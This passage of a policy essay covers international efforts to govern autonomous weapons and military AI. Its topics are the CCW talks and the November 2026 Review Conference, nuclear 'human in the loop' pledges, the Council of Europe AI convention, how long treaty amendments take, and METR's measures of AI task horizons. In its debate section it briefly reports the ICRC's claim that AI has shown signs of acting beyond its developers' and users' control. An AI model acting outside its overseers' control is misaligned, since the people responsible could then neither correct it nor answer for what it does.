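In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, these states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations (United Nations, 2025), but the parties did not debate the paper. Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties had cut the meeting from three days to one after procedural disputes, then skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half.

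Supporters had larger majorities at the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, went further and called on them to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, as reported by Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

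The resolution that 163 states voted for called for an "instrument", which could be non-binding, so the vote does not show that all of them want a treaty. At the Review Conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower count for binding rules, close to the press figure of about 100. Those states are a large majority of the states that take part in these debates, but most of the leading military powers are not among them.

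### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters say that general rules are no longer enough. Austria warned that without legal clarity each country would develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the law. New Zealand wanted common obligations that would last. In den Bosch told Reuters that the law of armed conflict places duties on states and individuals, and that some governments fear nobody will answer for what a machine does. After the conference the ICRC added that AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users. This is a good reason to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, but a weaker reason to restrict an interceptor with one narrow task.

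The United States made the opposing case in a working paper of 4 November, arguing that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also repeated its argument about sparing civilians and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. India worried about stigmatizing a technology with legitimate uses.

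The point about speed is fair, since a treaty can take years to enter into force. Supporters can reply that rules matter most when following them puts an army at a disadvantage, and that voluntary rules are weakest then. The claim that nobody has shown a need for new limits is less persuasive. The group could not even agree on when a modified weapon needs another legal review, which suggests that existing law leaves questions open.

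Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but objected that a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. Japan had argued in 2024 for "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and wanted all the states with advanced technology to take part. On this view, a weak text that includes Russia and the United States may do more good than a strict one that they ignore. But this approach lets the least willing governments set the standard for everyone else.

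A protocol to the CCW binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could let others conclude one without joining it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention has. Opponents presumably fear that a protocol would affect them even if they stayed out, for example through pressure from allies or a later argument that it reflects customary law. Türkiye's careful statement about customary law in September is consistent with this explanation.

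### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the end of the September session, every government accepted that the group should continue in some form, but they disagreed about what it should produce and how quickly.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft of a new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
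| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the responsible committee | Draft of a new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | Document of open legal nature | 2028 | 10 a year |

According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the seven states made their proposal in October. Schialer then offered an extra year. Norway suggested a compromise in which governments would start negotiating at once but leave room for a mix of prohibitions, regulations and guidelines. A binding instrument would be one aim of the talks, but not a condition for starting them. France was also willing to negotiate but said it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus.

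Some supporters preferred no mandate to a weak one. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if the group was only going to repeat itself. The ICRC's delegate repeatedly told the September meeting that the old mandate was complete.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Reuters (2026) reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* that Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

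Russia had said in September that the group should remain a forum for discussion. The United States and Israel opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

The group's mandate was about to expire, so under the consensus rule a single government could have ended the process. Opponents of a treaty had a reason to keep it going, because a conference that produced nothing would have given supporters a much stronger case for taking the subject elsewhere. Russia had called moving it to any other forum counterproductive, and the United States also wanted to keep it in the CCW, where each has a veto. This probably explains why opponents accepted more than discussion, and why supporters did not get more than they did.

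### What the new mandate settles

The conference endorsed the September elements and asked the GGE to turn them into a document setting out how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The group again works by consensus and without prejudging the document's nature. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due in 2028, is to recommend a legal form for the document, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞.

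The mandate uses the verb "elaborate", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, and does not include the word "negotiate". This is less of a defeat for supporters than it sounds, because the General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 to start work on a convention against cybercrime, which states adopted five years later. But the Assembly had specified a convention in that case.

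Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems about right. The group now has to write a whole document instead of a list of parts, and it has two years instead of three. But governments have again postponed the decision on legal form, and they will face it under the same rule that prevented them from deciding in 2026.

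### What remains for 2027 and 2028

The group's first sessions are due on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and the chair will brief the parties that November. Drafting will reopen the questions the group dropped to reach agreement in September 2026, including unpredictable weapons, weapons that target people, changes to a mission and reviews after modification. Supporters can cite the earlier drafts as evidence that wording exists, though opponents can reply that the adopted report is the limit of what everyone accepts.

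In 2028 a single objection could stop the group from recommending a protocol or the parties from adopting one. Even if the parties adopted one immediately, under the CCW it would take effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have the UN convene a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate would be just enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single state could probably still block it.

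Supporters could avoid the veto only by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should prepare to consider this. South Africa, which wants a treaty, has warned that spreading the talks over several forums could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could ban weapons that target people and strictly limit others, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join it at first.

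## Agreements on AI since 2022 that rest on human control

While diplomats in the CCW argued over a text on autonomous weapons, governments also made much shorter promises to keep some human control over AI. The officials who wrote them knew that a machine might replace the human operator. Most of these promises concern nuclear weapons. No nuclear arms treaty specifies who or what may order a launch, so governments were writing a human-operator requirement from scratch.

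### Promises about nuclear launch, 2022 to 2024

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In it, the three states promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons.

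"Informing" covers what happens before a leader decides, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile. "Executing" covers what happens afterwards, such as transmitting the order. The word "critical" is the most open to interpretation, because the three governments did not list the critical actions and each can decide which ones qualify. They did not mention AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation.

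The paper has no legal force. Its sponsors offered the promise for the conference to endorse, but the conference ended without an agreed final document. Each government has since restated the idea in its own words, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements. Even the American versions differ. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. In a defence act for 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which does not mention informing those decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 is the widest of the three if read literally, because it includes informing again, promises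 a human in the loop "in all cases" and omits the word "critical".

In February 2023 the United States also sought support from other countries by publishing a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The first version was non-binding and reserved decisions on nuclear use for humans, according to a news story reposted as The Broodle's *Should algorithms control nuclear weapons launch codes*. The final version, published in November 2023, omitted the sentence on nuclear use. It kept more general provisions that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states endorsed this version, but China and Russia did not.

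China made a commitment with the United States on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision, not the steps before and after it.

The difference would matter in a false alarm. Suppose warning software produces a false report of incoming missiles, and an American president orders a launch in response. The government has kept the 2024 promise, since a person made the decision. It has also kept the 2022 promise if officers checked the alert against other radar and satellite data before passing it on, because people then took part in informing the president. If the alert went straight to the president's screen, the government has broken the 2022 promise, though it could argue that a warning of incoming missiles was not critical.

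### The General Assembly's demand and the votes against it

Mexico brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. These networks collect warnings, support planning and carry orders.

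The resolution's demand therefore applies to whole networks. For example, it would require human control over a program that schedules repairs to a military satellite link. The 2022 promise probably would not, because repair schedules are hardly critical to a launch decision.

In the next paragraph the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they put this into practice. The Assembly can only recommend, so "demands" is a strong verb for it to use. Mexico's delegate assured the other governments that the draft created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The only guaranteed follow-up was an item on the Assembly's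 agenda for 2026.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have nevertheless publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons.

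- France, Britain and the United States said in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves, and China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to RSIS.
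- India said that the subject involved concepts "on which there is a lack of common understanding", as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records. It also did not want to stigmatize a whole technology.
- Pakistan objected that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose, and that it ignored risks outside command and control.

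The Western complaint is accurate but a weak reason to vote against the resolution. The preamble credits AI with possible benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but does not mention that AI might improve early warning. Switzerland voted in favour even though it said the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems to explain better why they voted against a principle they already accept.

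The United States was blunter about a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the U.S. delegation warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before.

Some supporters were disappointed as well. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* called the resolution an important step but noted that its language does not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command. That is correct, because a state can comply by supervising the AI it installs.

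### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The most specific account of what they agreed comes from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in a CNBC television interview on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent ranked this among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

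*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI" is the administration's term for superintelligence. The first condition covers every military decision SI makes but requires only that people be involved, while the second rules out autonomy only for major actions, and Bessent did not explain which actions are major. An air-defence system that shoots down one drone by itself would probably satisfy the second condition but might fail the first.

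Trump said only that the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, they should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese phrase is broader than Bessent's because it is not limited to armed forces, but it does not specify what people must do.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. So far, the only evidence for it is one American official's account. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

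An unwritten agreement can bind states. The Law of Treaties Convention covers only written agreements, but Article 3 provides that others can have legal force. The governments must intend to create obligations, however, and nothing either side said about Shenzhen suggests that they did. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

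Bessent's version covers far more than the Biden–Xi statement, which was limited to the use of nuclear weapons. It is also much easier to abandon, because if a Chinese official said next year that the leaders had only discussed the idea, the United States would have no agreed text to cite.

### Oversight in a civilian treaty

The Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty among these texts. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, the human rights organization to which most European countries belong. The European Union, Britain and the United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. To take effect, it needs the consent of five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, and signing alone does not count as consent. The convention excludes national defence, so it does not apply to nuclear command or weapons.

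The convention does not make human control a general requirement. Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. A regulator, an audit or a certification scheme could provide that oversight without involving a person in each decision. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system. The explanatory report published with the convention gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard.

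Suppose a welfare office uses software to decide housing benefit claims, and the software wrongly rejects a family. The office may be able to comply with a requirement for human oversight without having an official approve each rejection, as long as the family can quickly get a person to review the case and reverse the decision. Whether that is adequate depends on the stakes. Paying the benefit late can correct the error, but it might not be enough if the family has lost its home in the meantime. Reviewing a nuclear launch afterward would be worthless, so "human oversight" has to mean something different there.

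### What the texts require and what they leave undefined

| Text | Who made the commitment | Legal force | Means of checking | Provision for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear paper, 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | None | None | None |
| Political declaration, 2023 | More than fifty states | None | Endorsers publish information about their own measures | Further discussion among endorsers |
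| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | China, United States | None | None | None |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Recommendation | Voluntary information from nuclear-weapon states | An agenda item for 2026 |
| Shenzhen talks, 2026 | China and the United States, by Bessent's account | None evident | None announced | None announced |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States and organizations that ratify | Binding on them once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties; national supervisory bodies | Amendment, which every party must accept |

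The convention's conference of the parties can also recommend how to interpret the text. If all the parties agreed on such a recommendation, it could amount to a subsequent agreement on how much oversight is adequate. The political texts have no comparable procedure. A government that changes its mind about one of them can publish a statement with different wording or stop repeating the old wording.

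Of the four kinds of human-operator requirement, these texts rely most on control. The 2022 paper adds "involvement", a loose form of presence that a government could satisfy by keeping an officer in the room. The first half of Bessent's formula requires only that. Answerability appears in the 2023 declaration, through the chain of command, and in the Council of Europe convention, which requires accountability for harm to human rights. China also favours answerability, and said in a November 2025 white paper, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

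Of these agreements, only the 2023 declaration deals with training, and none of the nuclear statements requires the person in the loop to understand the software. ICAO, by contrast, required remote pilots to hold a licence. A nuclear officer who checks an alert from a program that nobody on duty understands would be in much the same position as the Patriot officer in Iraq, who gave an order without understanding what the system would do.

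The central terms are also unclear. Under the US Defense Department's 2012 definitions, a human is "in the loop" if an operator has to select and authorize each target, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop an attack. These definitions work for a missile battery but are hard to apply to a warning system, which selects no targets, even though the American promise of a human in the loop also covers informing the president. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states broadly agree on keeping human control but have yet to define which specific actions it applies to.

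Automatic retaliation is a harder case than the false alarm. A country could have a system that launches missiles by itself if nuclear explosions destroy the capital and the leadership stops responding. The country's leader would have approved the system in peacetime and could have switched it off at any time. Under the 2024 wording, the government could claim that a human controlled the decision in advance, much as a remote pilot chooses beforehand what the aircraft will do if the link fails. The 2022 wording is harder to get around, because nobody is involved when the system executes the order. The Assembly's phrase about systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" seems meant to cover such a system, but a lawyer could still argue that the leader had initiated the decision years earlier.

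### The case for vague wording and the case against

The main merit of the vague wording is that states have accepted it. All five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed some form of human control, and so have India and Pakistan. They could hardly have agreed on anything detailed. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five, found that the way each brings AI into these systems reflects its own doctrine, military culture and relations between soldiers and politicians. A precise rule that suits a country whose president has sole authority to launch might not suit one that divides that authority. Precision would also require governments to describe how their launch systems work, which they are reluctant to do.

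Loose promises can also last. The United States kept its promise after a change of president, and the Trump administration restated it in stronger terms six months after voting against the Assembly's resolution. RSIS defends that resolution as a first step that gives states a common reference and a place to work out what control and oversight mean.

One objection is that the parties may not have agreed on anything. The same study of the five nuclear powers reports that they all accept the idea of "humans-in-the-loop" but that it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. India gave the lack of shared concepts as a reason for abstaining in 2025. Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right that the terms are not clearly defined, but its own formula, that human involvement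 and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, is no more exact.

Because nobody has defined the promise, it is also nearly impossible for others to prove that a state has broken it. Outsiders cannot inspect the software in a command bunker, and if they could, they would have no agreed standard to compare it with. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. States without nuclear weapons cannot do this for them. According to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons at a conference in early December 2026, but the nuclear powers did not attend.

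The vagueness matters more for warning and advice than for the decision to start a nuclear war. Few leaders are likely to want software to make that decision, so the promise to leave it to humans is easy to keep and probably sincere, however it is worded. The texts differ most on warning and advice, and all five powers see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions, so they have a reason to interpret their promises narrowly there.

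## How long each adaptation took, and why

No government has yet had to amend one of these promises about AI, so the older regimes are the best available evidence of how long a change might take. Dates in the table later than early December 2026 are planned.

| Instrument | First formal discussion | Mandate or formal draft | Adoption | Effect | Discussion to effect | Adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
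| 1968 Road Convention, Article 8(5bis) | 2011 | Early 2014 | 26 March 2014 | 23 March 2016 | About 5 years | 24 months |
| 1968 Road Convention, Article 34bis | July 2015 | July 2020 | September 2020 | 14 July 2022 | 7 years | 22 months |
| Convention on automated vehicles in traffic | By 2020 | By 2022 | None | None | Unfinished | None |
| Vehicle rules for ADS | About 2016 | About 2021 | 24 June 2026 | Global regulation: same day. Regulation 185: about January 2027 | 10 to 11 years | Up to 7 months |
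| Remote-pilot standards, first package | 2005 | April 2007 | March 2012 | 15 November 2012 | 7 to 8 years | 8 months |
| Remote-pilot standards, operations | 2005 | April 2007 | 18 March 2024 | 26 November 2026 | About 21 years | 32 months |
| MASS Code, non-binding | 2017 | May 2021 | May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | About 9 years | 6 weeks |
| MASS Code, binding | 2017 | 2028 | By 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2032 | About 15 years | 18 months |
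| CCW text on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | November 2023 | Elements: September 2026. Full document: due 2028 | None | Unfinished after 13 years | None |

### When the clock starts

The 2026 vehicle rules took two, five or ten years, depending on the source. Sidley puts the whole effort at roughly ten years. The session reports on GlobalAutoRegs describe five years of drafting, while Connected Automated Driving describes two years of intensive drafting after a decade of groundwork. The carmakers' association told WP.29 that its working party had finished quickly.

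The road amendments also took less time when counted from a later starting point. The first took about five years from WP.1's 2011 paper, but two from the formal proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014). Article 34bis took seven years from the first proposal, but two years and four days from the revised text that UNECE (2020) issued on 10 July 2020.

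Measuring from a later starting point can change which process looks slow. The CCW's experts went from a drafting mandate to an agreed text in under three years, while IMO took five years for the MASS Code and ICAO took five for its first package. This comparison makes the CCW look faster than it was, because the experts produced only the parts of a document, and governments had already spent ten years reaching the mandate.

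Measuring from the first formal discussion is therefore fairer than measuring from the mandate, because governments can delay by arguing over the mandate. The measure is still rough, since the date depends on when somebody happened to submit a paper, and for the vehicle rules it comes only from a participant's recollection. The end point is also debatable. The UK government (2021) called Article 34bis the first binding international law on automated vehicles, which would mean that the wait for binding law ended in 2022 and that the 2016 amendment on driver assistance does not count.

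### What silence can speed up

Tacit acceptance makes the last stage short and predictable. For amendments to the 1968 Road Convention, that stage lasts a fixed eighteen months. Tacit acceptance is also routine for vehicle regulations. The United Nations (2022) reported that no party applying one such regulation had objected to a set of changes, which then bound all those parties.

Article 34bis took seven years, but only 22 months of that, about a quarter, came after WP.1 adopted it. Governments spent the rest agreeing on a text, a stage that counting silence as consent does not shorten.

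The 1949 Road Convention provides the best evidence in the transport record that procedure matters. Four of the five sponsors of the first amendment to the 1968 text failed to amend the 1949 convention, where silence did not count as consent as it did under the 1968 text. The comparison is imperfect because the two conventions have different members and some parties to the older one thought its text was already flexible enough. Still, only two parties accepted the first amendment to the 1968 text in writing, and a rule requiring written acceptance from two-thirds of the parties would have needed 49. More governments would surely have written if the amendment had depended on it, but getting another 47 acceptances would have been slow.

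Procedure does not fully explain how long each adaptation took. ICAO also uses tacit acceptance, but its operating standards took longer than anything else in the table. The size of the job probably explains much of this. Article 34bis is one short article and two definitions, whereas ICAO had to write rules on licences, airworthiness, radio links and airline operations. Consensus is not always slow, since the global version of the 2026 vehicle rules needed it and passed on the same day as the other version.

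### The Montreal Protocol's two procedures

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides a cleaner test. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It originally required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, a family of these chemicals, by the late 1990s. The drafters expected the science to change and gave the parties two ways to change the rules.

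The first is adjustment, under Article 2(9), which applies to substances the protocol already controls. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The UN then notifies every party, and six months later the new limit binds them all without ratification, including any that voted against it. A party can opt out only by leaving the treaty.

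The second is amendment, which the parties need to control a new substance. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

At a meeting in London on 29 June 1990, the parties used both procedures. The adjustment replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment extended the protocol to more chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. It took effect on 10 August 1992, after more than 25 months, and at first only for the states that had ratified it. The same governments made both decisions at the same meeting for the same purpose, so most of the seventeen-month difference must be due to procedure. In 1992 they used adjustment again to move the CFC phase-out in industrialized countries forward to 1996.

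Adjustment changes numbers, and human-operator requirements contain few of them. The closest equivalent in the road rules is the speed limit for automated lane keeping, but WP.29 raised that limit, which gave manufacturers more freedom. The parties to the Montreal Protocol made a much larger concession when they accepted in advance that a majority could impose stricter limits on them. The help they had in doing so included regular reports from expert panels and the development of substitutes by chemical companies.

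### Experts, customers and a shared purpose

Standing technical bodies seem to speed up drafting. WP.29's working party, ICAO's panels and IMO's safety committee bring many of the same specialists back year after year, while the CCW's experts had ten days a year, or thirty days over their whole last mandate. But WP.1 is also a standing body, and it has produced two amendments and no convention. Its members had the expertise but disagreed over who the driver is.

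Industry demand explains the cases better. Carmakers needed permission to sell their systems and pressed for it. In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the working party says that a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks". Nobody was waiting like that for the traffic convention. Armies do not need a treaty's permission to buy an autonomous weapon, so a delay at the CCW does not hold them back and may suit them. Demand was not always enough, though, since carmakers presumably wanted the 1949 convention amended as much as the 1968 one, and they did not get it.

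Agreement on purpose is harder to test, because the usual evidence for it is that governments eventually agreed on a text. To avoid circular reasoning, the test has to use what governments said beforehand. By 2018, road delegations could agree on how automated vehicles ought to behave while still disputing whether Article 8 allowed them. That same year, five military powers at the CCW rejected negotiating any new law. The word "deemed" allowed the road delegations to work around their dispute, but no wording could have done so for long at the CCW, because governments there disagreed about whether to have a new rule at all.

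### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1998

The CCW banned blinding laser weapons while major powers were developing them, and it did so under the same consensus rule that governs its talks on autonomy. Military rivalry alone may therefore not explain why those talks have moved slowly.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of anti-personnel lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought together laser engineers, eye specialists and military lawyers to work out what such weapons would do to people and whether existing law prohibited them. Governments were in no hurry to act, but the CCW's parties decided to hold a review conference, mainly because of landmines, and Sweden used the preparations in 1994 and 1995 to press for a laser protocol.

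By then, the US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser that was designed for use against optical sights but could also blind the person looking through them, and a Chinese manufacturer was marketing a portable laser. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but on 1 September 1995 it announced a policy against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted Protocol IV six weeks later, on 13 October. It took effect on 30 July 1998, after twenty states had consented.

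The protocol was adopted nine years after the Red Cross conference, but less than two years after serious negotiation began. It took almost three more years to enter into force. People who cite it as a quick success are counting from the start of serious negotiation.

The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not ban rangefinders and target designators, even if they blind somebody by accident. Armies therefore kept the lasers they valued most and gave up a weapon that few had deployed and that an enemy could have used against their own pilots and gunners.

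The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the laser protocol as proof that early action works, because states agreed on it before the weapons it bans were widely used. The protocol shows that rival armies can give up a weapon by consensus, but it is a weaker precedent for autonomy, a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that many armies already use against incoming missiles. A narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would resemble the laser protocol more closely. Rivalry probably blocks agreement only when armies value what they would have to give up.

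### Causes that arrive together

The table has nine rows, and there are at least five possible causes, most of which occur together. The CCW's work on autonomy has a consensus rule, few meeting days, no industry asking for permission, no shared purpose and rival armies. The vehicle rules had the opposite of nearly all these conditions, so we can learn almost nothing about which cause mattered most by comparing the two. The rows are also not independent, because four of them concern road traffic, where the same governments, and sometimes the same officials, took part each time.

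Pairs of cases that share most of their features are more useful for explaining how long adaptation took. The two London decisions of 1990 differed in procedure and almost nothing else, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of procedure. The two road conventions also allow this comparison, but they were less alike in other respects. The same UN commission worked on the vehicle rules and the unfinished traffic convention in the same years, but industry wanted the vehicle rules, while the convention had to define a driver. Nobody can tell how much each of these two differences contributed.

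Once governments have a text, procedure seems to determine how long a change takes. Whether they get a text probably depends more on what they would have to give up or admit. The evidence for this second claim is much weaker than for the first, since it comes largely from the laser protocol and one failed negotiation.

### Treaty time and the pace of AI

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert needs to do a task that the model is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the software can run unattended.

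*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (emptysqua.re) reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

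At that rate, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times, a 32-fold increase, during the eighteen months that an amendment to the 1968 Road Convention waits for objections and then for entry into force. It would double nearly seven times, increasing by a factor of about 100, during the CCW's new two-year mandate. Starting from tasks that take a person one working week, models would reach tasks that take about two years by the time the experts report in 2028. Extending the calculation to 2032, when the binding MASS Code is due, gives a factor of more than 100,000, which mostly suggests that the trend should not be extrapolated that far.

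The time horizons are much less certain than their trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks, and most of the human completion times in the newer set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the older analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

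Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not reflect equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

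A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts. In METR's new results, models also did worse on judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and none of the evaluations was good enough.

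If Naam is right, the hundredfold figure for 2028 is far too high for most practical work. But even the older doubling time of seven months gives a sixfold increase in eighteen months. Negotiators would be unwise to assume that the systems in use when a rule takes effect will resemble those in the drafters' examples.

The comparison fits some regimes in the table better than others. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and being able to debug a program for a week doesn't mean a model can dock a ship. IMO adopted its code while crewless ships were still rare, whereas the rules for autonomous road vehicles came after companies were already carrying passengers in them.

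### Slowness as a safeguard and as a failure

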